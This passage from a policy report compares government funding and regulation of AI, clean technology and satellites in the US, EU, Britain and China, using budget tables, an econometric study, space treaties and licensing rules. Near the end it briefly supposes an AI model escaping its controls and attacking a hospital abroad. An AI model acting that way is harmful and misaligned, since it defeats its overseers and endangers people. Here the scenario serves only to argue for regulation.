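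The EU's answer is IRIS², a planned network of about 290 satellites for governments, armed forces and businesses. In 2022 the Commission expected it to cost €6 billion, including €2.4 billion from the EU. The contract signed in December 2024 put the total at €10.6 billion, with €6.5 billion (61 percent) from the EU and ESA and the rest from three satellite operators, SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat. Part of the public money depends on future EU budgets, as it does for the AI gigafactories. The operators may sell spare capacity to private customers. IRIS² has a better chance of succeeding than the Galileo partnership did, because companies already pay for satellite communications and the EU has promised to be a large customer. But service is not due until about 2030, and Starlink already has thousands of satellites in orbit.

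China is building two rival satellite networks. A state-owned company plans about 13,000 satellites for Guowang, and Shanghai's city government backs Qianfan, whose operator raised 6.7 billion yuan in 2024 from investors including a national state fund. The two operators had launched fewer than 300 satellites between them by the end of 2025. Neither publishes a full budget, so the cost to the public is as hard to establish as that of China's AI funds.

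In July 2020 Britain and the Indian group Bharti bought OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite broadband company with a partly built network. Britain paid $500 million for its share. The business department's most senior official asked the minister for a written order because she could not confirm that the purchase was good value. OneWeb's satellites provide internet access and were not designed for navigation, though some supporters presented OneWeb as a replacement for Galileo. The company finished its network of more than 600 satellites and merged with Eutelsat in 2023, which left Britain with about 11 percent of the combined firm. By February 2025 that stake was worth less than £100 million. The share price recovered when European governments began to look for alternatives to Starlink, and later that year Britain invested another €163 million to keep its stake from shrinking.

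Most of Britain's public money for space goes through ESA, which is separate from the EU and which Britain never left. Britain pledged £1.84 billion in 2022 and about €1.7 billion in 2025, each time to fund several years of programmes. ESA awards contracts to each country's firms roughly in proportion to what the country pays. British manufacturers can therefore count on some of the work, although ESA may pay more than it would if it chose the cheapest bidder.

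## Where does AI rank against clean technology and satellites, and is it underfunded?

Clean technology receives more public money than AI in the United States, the EU and Britain, and probably in China too. Whether AI or satellites rank second depends on how much chip funding and military space spending one counts. A low rank doesn't prove that AI is underfunded, because private investors pay for much of its development.

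### Yearly support compared

The table converts each government's support into dollars a year at average 2024 exchange rates, then divides it by 2024 GDP. The low end of each range counts money clearly linked to the technology, and the high end adds money with a looser link. The underlying figures date from 2023 to 2026, apart from a few multi-year averages. Confidence is "fair" where published figures cover most of the support and "low" where a large part is missing or assumed.

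| Government | Technology | Support per year | Share of GDP | What the low and high ends count | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | AI | $6–17 billion | 0.02–0.06% | AI awards; plus chip subsidies and the chip tax credit | Fair |
| US | Clean technology | $29–60 billion | 0.1–0.2% | Research, electric vehicles and batteries; or research and the tax credits Congress has since cut | Fair |
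| US | Satellites | $10–32 billion | 0.03–0.11% | Three military programmes; or the whole Space Force | Low |
| EU | AI | $2–9 billion | 0.01–0.05% | Commission, French and German plans; or estimated public AI research and hardware | Low |
| EU | Clean technology | $95–130 billion | 0.5–0.7% | Renewables, electric vehicles and research; plus energy-efficiency grants | Fair |
| EU | Satellites | $2–13 billion | 0.01–0.07% | The EU's own programmes; or all European space budgets except Britain's | Fair |
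| UK | AI | $0.6–1.4 billion | 0.02–0.04% | The AI Opportunities Action Plan; plus UKRI and the October Budget | Fair |
| UK | Clean technology | $12–15 billion | 0.3–0.4% | Tax breaks, price guarantees and research; plus Great British Energy | Low |
| UK | Satellites | $0.2–1.2 billion | 0.005–0.03% | The 2025 Eutelsat investment; or the whole space budget | Low |
| China | AI | $10–56 billion | 0.05–0.3% | The bottom of a "tens of billions" estimate; or Bank of America's forecast | Low |
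| China | Clean technology | $48–61 billion | 0.3% | Electric vehicles, batteries and research; plus subsidies for new appliances | Low |
| China | Satellites | $0.5–20 billion | 0.003–0.1% | BeiDou's reported cost over 20 years; or the whole space budget | Very low |

In the British row, for example, the conversion spreads the Action Plan's funding, UKRI's AI budget and the October money over four years each, and Great British Energy's money over five.

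AI, low end: £2 billion ÷ 4 = £0.5 billion × 1.28 = $0.64 billion

AI, high end: £0.5 billion + £0.4 billion + £0.17 billion = £1.07 billion × 1.28 = $1.37 billion

Clean technology, low end: $7 billion in vehicle tax breaks + $2.6 billion in price guarantees + $2.1 billion for research = $11.7 billion

Clean technology, high end: $8 billion + $2.6 billion + $2.1 billion + $2.1 billion for Great British Energy = $14.8 billion

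Satellites: €163 million × 1.08 = $0.18 billion at the low end, and $1.2 billion at the high end

UK GDP is about $3,640 billion, so the low figure for AI is 0.018 percent of GDP and the low figure for clean technology is 0.32 percent. Even using the high figure for AI, $1.37 billion, and the low figure for clean technology, $11.7 billion, clean technology gets more than eight times as much. The true gap is wider, because the clean technology figure leaves out the Renewables Obligation, an older scheme that supports wind and solar farms through electricity bills.

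The EU's AI figure leaves out €48 billion in pay for public-sector IT specialists, the weakest part of the OECD estimate. Counting the OECD's full €69 billion would raise the EU's AI total to about $75 billion and close most of the gap with clean technology. The clean-technology figure includes price guarantees, many of which are paid for by European electricity customers rather than taxpayers. Without those guarantees, clean technology would still get at least $56 billion, about six times the highest figure for AI.

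The American clean technology figure is for a policy that is ending, because Congress has cut most of the credits. If Congress approved the Pentagon's $53.4 billion request for AI and coordination software, AI could overtake clean technology in one year.

Exchange rates also make Chinese spending look small. OECD (2026) puts China's total research spending at about half of America's at market exchange rates, but slightly above America's after adjusting for prices. The dollar amounts in the table therefore understate what China's money buys at home. The shares of GDP don't have this problem, because spending and GDP are converted at the same exchange rate.

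### Research budgets, where AI has no line

Research is the best area for checking the table, because statistical agencies collect government research budgets in a common format, though checking it still requires some arithmetic.

| Government | AI research | Energy research | Civil space research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | $2.2–3.9 billion | About $10 billion | About $11 billion |
| EU | $1–6 billion | Up to $17 billion | $7–8 billion |
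| UK | About $0.5 billion | $2.1 billion | At most $1.2 billion |
| China | $3–12 billion | About $13 billion | Unknown |

The United States no longer reports its energy research to the IEA, but IEA estimates suggest that energy receives nearly 5 percent of public research money there, as in Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) puts funding for all federal research at $202.3 billion in fiscal year 2024.

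$202.3 billion × 5% = about $10 billion

AI's $3.9 billion, on the wider definition, was 1.9 percent of the same total.

European governments spent $19 billion on energy research in 2024, according to IEA data. Subtracting Britain's $2.1 billion leaves about $17 billion, which still includes a little from Norway and Switzerland. In *Are governments still reaching for the stars?*, Undseth (2025) found that the EU and the United States each spent about 0.04 percent of GDP on civil space research in 2023. An estimate based on Eurostat data is nearly the same for the EU. Space took 5.5 percent of government research budgets in 2021, and that share of the 2024 total would be €7 billion.

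AI therefore ranks last in the United States, the EU and probably Britain. The order of clean technology and satellites is less certain. Energy research includes some work on fossil fuels, and the IEA classes 78 percent of the spending as low-emissions. Applying that share to the American figure gives about $8 billion, clearly less than spending on space. But civil space research includes planetary probes and excludes military satellites, so it's only a rough proxy for satellite programmes. In China, the top of the AI range almost reaches the energy estimate, so it's unclear which is larger.

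AI is hard to place because the official classification sorts research by its purpose. AllThatStats' *GBARD by socioeconomic objectives (NABS 2007)* reproduces the list, which has headings for energy, space, health, transport and farming, but none for AI. Research on using AI to detect cancer in scans belongs under health, and research on using it to forecast wind farm output belongs under energy. Mathematical research into why neural networks learn would probably come under "general advancement of knowledge".

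That last heading covers more than half of the EU's public research budgets. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus nearly doubles R&D funding over the past decade* (2026) reports Eurostat figures for 2025, when those budgets totalled €130.2 billion. University block grants made up 37.3 percent and other general research 18.4 percent. This money isn't earmarked for a practical purpose, but some of it pays for work on AI, batteries and satellites, so the official series understate spending on all three.

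Adding an AI heading would not be simple either. If statisticians moved the cancer model from health to AI, the health total would fall even though hospitals had lost no money. If they counted it under both, the categories would add up to more than the total. Space research is starting to pose a similar problem. Undseth notes that space is getting harder to follow in budgets as it turns from a goal in itself into a means to other ends.

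OECD economists have tried to get around this by reading descriptions of individual projects. They found that AI-related research funding from 13 agencies in eight countries grew from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021). The method can show growth within those agencies, but a selection of agencies from eight countries can't be used to rank AI against energy.

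It is clearer how budgets are changing than how large they are. Government research budgets across the OECD fell by 4.1 percent in 2024 after inflation, and those for energy and the environment fell by 8 percent. Defence research budgets were among the few to grow, rising by 11.5 percent in the EU. Any increase for AI now has to come out of a shrinking total, unless defence ministries pay for it.

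### The order changes with the measure

Clean technology receives the most total support everywhere except perhaps China, where its range overlaps with AI's. Satellites probably come second in the United States, because of the Space Force, and AI probably comes second in China. In the EU and Britain, the ranges for AI and satellites overlap too much to rank them.

Measuring public money as a share of all investment turns the order upside down. The best available figures are global for space and energy but American for AI:

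Space: €119 billion ÷ (€119 billion + €11.7 billion) = 91%

Energy: $405 billion ÷ $3.3 trillion = 12%

American AI: $5.9 billion ÷ ($5.9 billion + $285.9 billion) = 2%

The energy total, from IEA figures for 2025, covers more than clean technology, whose own public share could be higher or lower. The space figure leaves out what firms such as SpaceX invest from their own revenue, so it overstates the government share. Including the chip subsidies and tax credit raises American AI's public share to about 6 percent. All three shares could change considerably without altering the ranking.

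But the American result doesn't hold in other countries. On the OECD's wide definition, the public sector made 27 percent of Europe's AI investment in 2023. Bank of America expected China's AI investment to total $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, with the government providing $56 billion, or 57 to 67 percent. If that forecast is roughly right, AI in China depends on the state much more than energy does worldwide.

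### First on the lists, last in the budgets

AI ranks much higher on official lists of priority technologies than it does in budgets. The White House's 2024 list of critical technologies included AI, clean energy and space systems among 18 unranked fields. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its own list from 14 fields to six, keeping AI but dropping renewable energy and space technology.

In 2023 the European Commission named ten critical technology areas and identified AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four most sensitive. Energy and space were among the other six. Britain chose five critical technologies the same year, including AI but neither clean energy nor satellites. China's plan for 2021–2025 put AI first among seven frontier fields, which also included space exploration. Clean energy appeared elsewhere in the plan, among industries to expand.

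These lists serve different purposes from a budget. Officials use some of them to decide which exports or foreign takeovers to watch, and that monitoring costs little. A mature technology may also need money long after it has stopped being a research priority, as with Germany's 20-year payments to the owners of solar panels.

The American research request for fiscal year 2026 is a better test, because everything in it competed for the same money. The President asked for 6 percent less for federal research overall than in 2025, but about a third less for AI on the wider definition. The overall cut would have been larger without the $37.1 billion in supplemental funding that the Pentagon expected. Even so, the request cut AI by more than the average, although the administration calls AI a national priority.

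The ranking is less clear in the Commission's proposal for 2028–2034. Its competitiveness fund would have over €50 billion for digital technology, roughly €26 billion for the clean transition, and about €130 billion for defence, security and space together. Digital technology would get about twice as much as clean technology from this fund, but the Commission also counts about €40 billion from the Innovation Fund towards the clean transition, which would put clean technology ahead. AI would get only part of the digital money and satellites only part of the €130 billion, so these figures don't show which of the two would get more.

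### When does a market need public money?

A technology is underfunded if more public money would bring benefits greater than its cost. How its funding ranks against that of other technologies doesn't show whether this is the case. To judge whether a technology is underfunded, economists usually look for a reason why private investors would leave worthwhile work undone.

| Reason | Clean technology | Satellites | AI |
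|---|---|---|---|
| Polluters don't pay for the damage they cause | Strong | Weak | None; data centres add to demand for power |
| Nobody can charge for a shared service | Weak | Strong for navigation and weather, weak for broadband | Weak for chatbots, strong for open data and published safety tests |
| Competitors benefit from one firm's research | Strong | Moderate | Strong for basic research |
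| The country depends on foreign suppliers | Solar panels, batteries | Launches, broadband | Chips, cloud services, leading models |

Clean technology reduces pollution, which is an argument for subsidies that does not apply to AI. A coal plant that pays nothing for its emissions can undercut a wind farm, even though the wind farm is better for everyone nearby. A carbon price partly corrects this, so the case for subsidies is weaker where one exists.

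Navigation satellites have the clearest case for full public funding because their signal is free and brings in no revenue from users. AI companies can charge users for each question they ask. But nobody makes much money from publishing a test that shows which models help people write malware, even if every bank and hospital would benefit from it.

Research spillovers affect all three technologies. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the product that became Google's main rival. Google captured only part of the transformer's value but has kept investing heavily, so spillovers haven't stopped the leading firms from doing research. Spillovers are more likely to discourage slow, basic research that has no use in products yet.

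European governments most often justify public spending on AI by citing their dependence on foreign suppliers, an argument that applies equally to solar panels and rockets. The argument holds only if the spending reduces that dependence. An EU-funded computing centre that runs on American chips protects its users from losing access to a foreign cloud service, but not from an American ban on chip exports.

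A shortage of finance also affects hardware in particular. Undseth lists high research costs, long waits and small markets as reasons space companies struggle to find investors. In energy, the first full-size plant of a new kind is often too expensive for venture capital and too risky for a bank. The IEA calls this gap the "missing middle". A company with a promising way to make low-emissions steel may need several hundred million dollars before it has sold anything.

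### What private money covers

Few AI companies in the United States can complain of being underfunded. Stanford HAI puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. That is about 49 times what federal agencies awarded for AI in 2024 and 14 times their total awards from 2013 to 2024. A federal subsidy for another commercial chatbot would probably change little.

Capital is scarcer elsewhere. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives totals for each region, and dividing them by GDP shows the difference in scale:

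| Where the AI firms are | Venture capital, 2025 | Share of 2024 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 0.66% |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 0.38% |
| EU | $15.8 billion | 0.08% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 0.07% |

The EU therefore has a better case for public finance than the United States or Britain. Britain's figure is fragile, though, because three deals made up about half of it. China's figure is low partly because the government already fills much of the gap.

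The AI boom may strengthen the case for government spending on clean technology. Venture capital for energy start-ups fell for the third year running in 2025, to $27 billion, and the IEA says that large general investors had shifted from energy to AI. The agency suggests that governments step in temporarily where this shift leaves promising energy projects without money. Higher interest rates and the end of a boom in electric vehicles also contributed to the fall.

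Commercial investment is a poor substitute for public funding of some kinds of AI research. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) summarises a report by the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, which puts US federal spending on non-military AI research at around $3 billion a year since 2023. That is less than a tenth of the $32 billion that a commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended in 2021.

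However, the $32 billion target itself needs justification. It would have been about 18 percent of the federal research request for 2026, more than the 15 percent that went to the National Institutes of Health for all of medicine. A commission on AI had no reason to consider what medicine or physics would lose. A better case for more money would identify particular gaps, such as the American testing centre's $10 million budget, and show what the next $50 million would buy.

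### Does public research lead to more AI?

Economists have measured the returns to public energy research over decades, but nothing comparable exists for AI. The closest evidence is *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, a working paper by Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) for the Greek think tank ELIAMEP. They found that 1 percent more public research spending raised AI patents per person by 0.27 percent.

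They labelled 2,064 European patents by hand as AI or not AI, then used these to train a simple program that classifies patents by their words. The program classed 208,634 of almost 1.4 million patents from 2003 to 2021 as AI. They then assigned each patent to the region where its inventors lived and compared each region's patenting with public research spending there in the previous year.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because governments may send research money to regions that are already good at AI or to regions that are falling behind. Evgenidis and colleagues therefore looked for changes in spending that were unrelated to local AI. They used national spending on defence research, which rises and falls with wars and international tension, and assumed that it mattered most in regions where many people had worked in the public sector in 2002. For example, if tension with Russia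 leads a government to spend more on defence research, research funding should rise more in regions that had many public employees, for reasons unrelated to their AI firms.

The plain comparison gave an effect of 0.05 percent, about a fifth of the main result. Evgenidis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the regional spending data, which would hide part of the true effect. Controlling for each region's earlier AI patents lowered the main estimate to between 0.18 and 0.21 percent. The effect was clear only from 2015 onwards.

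An imaginary region shows what 0.27 percent means. Suppose it spends €500 million a year on public research and produces 200 AI patents:

Extra spending: €500 million × 1% = €5 million

Extra AI patents: 200 × 0.27% = 0.54

Cost per extra AI patent: €5 million ÷ 0.54 = about €9 million

The €5 million is for research of every kind, so it would also produce medicines, materials and trained scientists. The study's main limit as a guide to AI policy is that it measures all public research together, so it doesn't show what each euro spent on AI research would achieve. The effect per euro could be much larger, or smaller if the few available AI researchers moved from one project to another.

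The patent count is also generous. The program classed 14 percent of all patents as AI in 2003, long before the current boom, and the words it found most useful for identifying AI included "method", "data" and "image". About half of the AI examples it learned from concerned computer vision, so it may have counted many ordinary cameras and scanners. Patents are a weak measure of language models because companies often keep their methods secret or publish them freely.

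The defence method has a weakness too. When tension rises, governments usually buy more equipment as well as more research, and orders for drones or sensors could lead firms to patent AI even without public research. Some of the effect attributed to public research would then come from military purchasing. The study is reasonable evidence that public research helps AI advance, but only weak evidence of how much.

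It also leaves open whether public money adds to private AI investment or replaces it, and the Chinese data on government funds can't show which. A more reliable test would compare start-ups that narrowly won free time on a public supercomputer with those that narrowly missed it. Europe's AI factories could run this test if they kept records of the applicants they turned down.

### Should governments build AI themselves?

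Some researchers want governments to run a large AI laboratory instead of subsidising companies. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries have funded together since 1954. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European version would need roughly €30–35 billion in its first three years. That is about €11 billion a year, or five times what the EU spends on its satellite programmes.

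Supporters point out that companies own most AI computing capacity. According to the Air Street Capital report, public bodies such as universities had 60 percent of it in 2019 and now have less than 20 percent. The largest company systems cost $7 billion, while government ones cost at most $600 million. A university team that wants to study how a frontier model behaves during training therefore has to ask a company for access, and the company can refuse or choose the research questions. A public laboratory could publish its methods, let outsiders inspect its models, and work on problems with few paying customers, such as safety or languages with few speakers.

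Smaller projects show that the idea can work. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They also published its training data and methods, which the largest companies don't do. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but a researcher studying why a model gives a certain answer may learn more from it than from a better model whose training data and methods are unpublished.

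The main objection is that AI differs from particle physics in ways that matter for the laboratory's design. No company would have built CERN's accelerator, because nobody would pay for the results, but several companies compete to build frontier models. An accelerator is useful for decades, whereas a leading model may be out of date within a year, so a laboratory that tried to keep up would need a new budget almost constantly. Air Street Capital projected that the top AI supercomputer would cost $200 billion by 2030 and need the power of nine nuclear reactors.

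Member countries would also argue over where to put the laboratory and which firms should get the contracts, as they did over Galileo. Public pay scales would make it hard to hire people whom companies offer millions. Some critics of the race to build more powerful AI fear that another frontier laboratory, even a well-meaning one, would speed up that race. Supporters answer that a public laboratory could concentrate on safety, though its funders might lose patience if it never produced a competitive model.

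These objections are much weaker against a laboratory that doesn't try to match the companies. Testing models, building open datasets and studying how systems fail all need a lot of computing power, but not the largest machine in the world. In November 2025 the EU launched a pilot called RAISE to bring together computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. It began with €107 million, about 1 percent of what the Brussels proposal would cost in a year.

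## Are the rules for AI stricter than those for satellites and clean technology?

The rules for AI are mostly not stricter. A company needs a government's permission before it operates a satellite, and a wind-farm developer needs planning consent and a grid connection before it can sell power, but most AI products need no approval. AI rules are stricter in a few respects, such as the size of EU fines and China's checks on public chatbots. Clean technology also benefits from rules that make its polluting competitors more expensive, and AI has almost nothing comparable.

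### Countries answer for their companies in space

Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* makes each country internationally responsible for what its companies and government agencies do in space. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. The space researcher Moriba Jah reads this to mean that nobody may operate in space without permission. The article does not specify how strict the permission must be, so national rules differ.

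The 1972 *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* makes the "launching state" liable for damage. This can be the country that launches the satellite, the one that procures the launch, or the one whose territory or facility the rocket leaves from. If a British company's satellite is launched from Florida, the United States is a launching state and Britain probably is too. According to UNOOSA, the UN's space office, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight regardless of fault, but for damage in space only if it was at fault.

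Countries have used the convention only once, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada claimed. Fault in orbit is much harder to prove. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, destroying both, neither country made a claim.

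Governments pass some of this risk on to companies. Britain, for example, normally requires the operator of a routine mission to insure against claims of up to €60 million.

### Radio frequencies and national licences

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same area can interfere with each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, therefore keeps a register of satellite frequencies. A company must apply through its government, which files the plan and then negotiates with governments that filed earlier.

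This gives governments a reason to claim frequencies for satellites that may never fly, so the ITU sets deadlines for large constellations. DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), a law firm's summary of new American rules, lists the deadlines: one satellite within seven years, 10 percent of the total within nine, half within 12 and all within 14. The ITU cannot fine anyone, so enforcement falls to national regulators.

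| Government | Launch and operation | Radio frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches; no single agency licenses the satellite itself | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
| United Kingdom | Civil Aviation Authority | Ofcom |
| EU | National governments, under about a dozen different space laws | National regulators |
| China | The defence-industry regulator licenses civilian launches | Industry ministry |

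In the US, the FCC's legal authority over a satellite covers only its radio, yet the radio licence has become the main way to control debris from commercial satellites.

### One satellite, from application to disposal

Suppose an American company wants to put a satellite into low orbit to collect data from sensors on farms. The launch company arranges the launch licence, and the satellite company applies to the FCC. The steps below follow the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a July order that replaces the old satellite rules. Some of its application rules take effect only after a White House budget review.

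The company submits details of its owners, its radio equipment and its plan to avoid creating debris. Within 30 days the FCC must either publish the application or tell the company what is missing. The public then usually has 15 days to comment. The FCC calls its new approach "default to yes", because it presumes that applications meeting its rules are in the public interest. Staff concentrate on exceptions, such as foreign ownership or a request to waive a rule. The FCC has no firm deadline for a decision, but it must explain any delay of more than 60 days after comments close.

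A company must have approval before it deploys a satellite. In 2018 a start-up called Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, partly because they might be too small to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. The new rules require every satellite in low orbit to be trackable, and presume that a satellite is trackable if its smallest dimension is at least 10 centimetres.

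A company with a large constellation can also seek priority in the use of shared frequencies. In return it must post a bond of $10 million, which shrinks as it deploys satellites:

B = $10 million × (1 − D ÷ 0.9A)

B is the bond, D is the number of satellites deployed and A is the number authorised. With 45 of 100 authorised satellites deployed, the bond is $10 million × (1 − 45 ÷ 90) = $5 million. It reaches zero at 90 satellites. The farm-sensor company doesn't need priority, so it pays no bond, but it must not interfere with other users.

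Once the satellite is in orbit, the company must share its predicted position with a tracking service. The FCC initially encourages an update every eight hours for low orbits. If the company receives a collision warning, it must take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk. Twice a year it must report close approaches, failed satellites and re-entries.

The licence normally lasts 20 years, but the satellite may stop working long before that. The company then has up to five years to remove it from low orbit, usually by letting it burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC introduced this limit in 2022, when the usual benchmark was 25 years. The new order makes an exception for a satellite that suffers a catastrophic failure.

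Penalties for debris have been small. The FCC imposed its first in 2023, when Dish paid $150,000 for leaving an old television satellite well short of its agreed disposal orbit. The FCC could also refuse an operator's next licence, which is a greater threat than a fine.

The July order makes licensing faster. TechFreedom (2026), an advocacy group, praised the rewrite for promoting "permissionless innovation", although operators still need a licence. For safety reasons, the group also wanted licences for satellites in high, fixed orbits to stay at 15 years, because ageing satellites may stop responding to commands. The FCC answered that operators retire satellites for engineering reasons, not because a licence expires. The leaders of the House Science Committee asked for a delay, but the commissioners adopted the order unanimously, as Neenan (2026) reports in *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing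 Order*. In September the FCC also exempted space activities from certain environmental rules, according to Jewett (2026), in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

### The EU Space Act is still a proposal

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed common rules for space activities, covering collisions and debris, cyber security, and environmental effects. The rules would replace Europe's mixture of national laws and apply from 2030. Foreign companies that serve European customers would also have to comply.

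In May 2026, EU governments were still divided over who would enforce the Space Act and how it should treat satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, argued that these satellites should meet the same technical standards as others because they can also collide or break up, as Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on Space Act* reports. His argument is convincing on debris, but defence ministries have good reasons not to share a satellite's exact position.

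The European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version of the EU Space Act in November by 72 votes to one. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reports that this version would exempt small firms from calculating their environmental footprint. The Commission could accept another country's rules as equivalent to the EU's only if that country opened its market to European operators. The acceptance would last four years, with a possible one-year renewal. The United States has formally objected to the proposal, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* (2026).

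In December, governments turned down a third rewrite of the text, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026). Parliament and the governments must agree on a text before it can become law, so a European operator's duties still depend on its home country.

### How rules create a market for clean technology

Under a carbon price, companies pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At €75 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour pays €67.50 for each megawatt-hour it sells, and a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes pays €30. A wind farm pays nothing, and it earns more when the carbon price raises the price of electricity.

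The EU has had a carbon market since 2005, and Britain and China started national ones in 2021. China has given companies most of their permits for free, in proportion to output, which weakens the incentive to cut coal-fired production. The United States has no national carbon price, although California and a group of northeastern states have their own. The EU has postponed a second market, for petrol and heating fuel, from 2027 to 2028.

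Vehicle emission standards work through averages. Suppose a carmaker's petrol cars emit 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and the limit for its whole fleet is 90 grams. Electric cars count as zero, so the company can comply by making them a quarter of its sales:

120 × 0.75 = 90

An emissions standard leaves a car company more choice than a sales mandate does, because the company can comply by making its petrol cars more efficient. Both the EU and the United States have retreated from these standards. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target for cutting new cars' emissions from 100 percent to 90 percent. The US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026.

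A sales mandate sets the share of electric cars directly. Britain's quota for 2026 is 33 percent, rising to 80 percent in 2030. Consider a company that sells 100,000 cars, 25,000 of them electric:

Shortfall: 33,000 − 25,000 = 8,000 cars

Maximum fine: 8,000 × £12,000 = £96 million

The company could avoid the fine by buying credits from a competitor that has exceeded its quota, or by cutting its prices to sell more electric cars. A £5,000 discount on an electric car is worthwhile if the extra sale avoids a £12,000 fine. In April 2025 ministers kept the quotas but cut the fine from £15,000 to £12,000 and gave carmakers more credit for selling cleaner petrol cars and hybrids. The mandate is therefore looser than its nominal quotas. The quota for 2025 was 28 percent, but electric cars made up about 23 percent of sales.

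California's mandate required 35 percent of new cars to be electric or plug-in hybrid from the 2026 model year, and 100 percent by 2035. California needs federal permission to set its own vehicle standards, which other states may then adopt. In June 2025 Trump signed a resolution of Congress cancelling that permission. California and ten other states sued, but California cannot enforce the mandate unless the permission is restored. A carmaker that had built a factory to meet the mandate lost part of its expected market within months.

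### Permits and grid connections

Companies that build clean technology also face strict rules. A solar farm may need consent from the local council, an environmental study and a connection to the grid. American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. In England, planning rules almost stopped new onshore wind farms between 2015 and 2024, while the government subsidised offshore wind.

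Governments can also halt projects they have already approved. In August 2025 the US government ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that had its permits and was about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later. The EU has tried to speed up approvals with a 2023 law that generally limits permit decisions to one year for onshore projects in areas chosen for renewable energy.

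### AI on the same five points

| Question | Satellites | Clean technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission before operating? | Every commercial operator | Builders of power plants and factories | Few: Chinese public chatbots, many medical tools, driverless taxis |
| Who is liable? | The launching state, which can recover money from the operator | Owners and manufacturers, under ordinary law | Unsettled between developers, businesses and users |
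| Who inspects? | Licensing agencies, mainly on paper; tracking services watch from the ground | Building inspectors, grid operators and emissions auditors | Depends on the use; many tools have no routine inspection |
| What must companies report? | Positions, close approaches and failures | Emissions and vehicle sales | Serious incidents, under some laws |
| Do the rules create demand? | A little | Strongly | Barely |

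The EU supports its satellite programme slightly by requiring new smartphones to use Galileo's signal to locate emergency callers. No comparable rule requires people to buy AI. China's adoption targets come closest, but they are goals for officials and do not require customers to buy it.

AI law mostly regulates products and their uses. Even for uses the EU classes as high-risk, the maker usually checks its own compliance. EU fines for AI could far exceed the fine Dish paid over its satellite. But a satellite operator can lose its permission to operate before anyone is hurt, while most AI companies deal with a regulator only after their product is on sale.

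Liability for AI is becoming a little clearer in Europe. New EU rules for products sold after December 9, 2026 treat software as a product. An injured person therefore does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but a job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm must rely on other laws. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

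All of these comparisons concern written rules, not how well governments enforce them. Prabhakar and colleagues note the same limit in their own study of AI policy. They also point out that existing policies often don't address AI agents, which can change another computer system before a person reviews what they are doing.

### Could governments license AI as they license satellites?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), also considered licences for developing or releasing such models, on the grounds that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly. In May 2025, however, Altman told the Senate that requiring approval before release would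 be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Supporters of regulation more often compare AI with medicines, aircraft or nuclear power, but satellites are also a useful comparison because a few companies dominate both fields and their mistakes can harm people in other countries. Training a frontier model costs so much that a regulator could probably name every company able to do it. A model that escapes its controls in California can attack a hospital in France, just as debris from one country's satellite can destroy another country's satellite.

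No treaty makes the United States answerable for what OpenAI's models do abroad. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, and a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their own developers, even if each chose a different method. But it would be hard to prove which model caused an attack, and the single payment under the space Liability Convention suggests that states would rarely collect compensation.

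The largest difference is that AI models, unlike satellites, can be easily copied. Once a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) are public, anyone can duplicate it. Withdrawing the developer's licence would not remove those copies, and neither could a rule like the five-year disposal rule for satellites. Regulators would therefore have to require a licence before release, and perhaps before training, when they know least about what the model can do.

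AI also changes faster than a satellite, whose design is largely fixed at launch. A developer may update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. If every update needed approval, even urgent security fixes could be delayed. The FCC is considering a partial solution to a similar problem. Under what DLA Piper describes as "operational envelopes", an operator would get approval for a range of activities and could then make changes within it. An AI regulator could do the same, but would first have to define a safe range.

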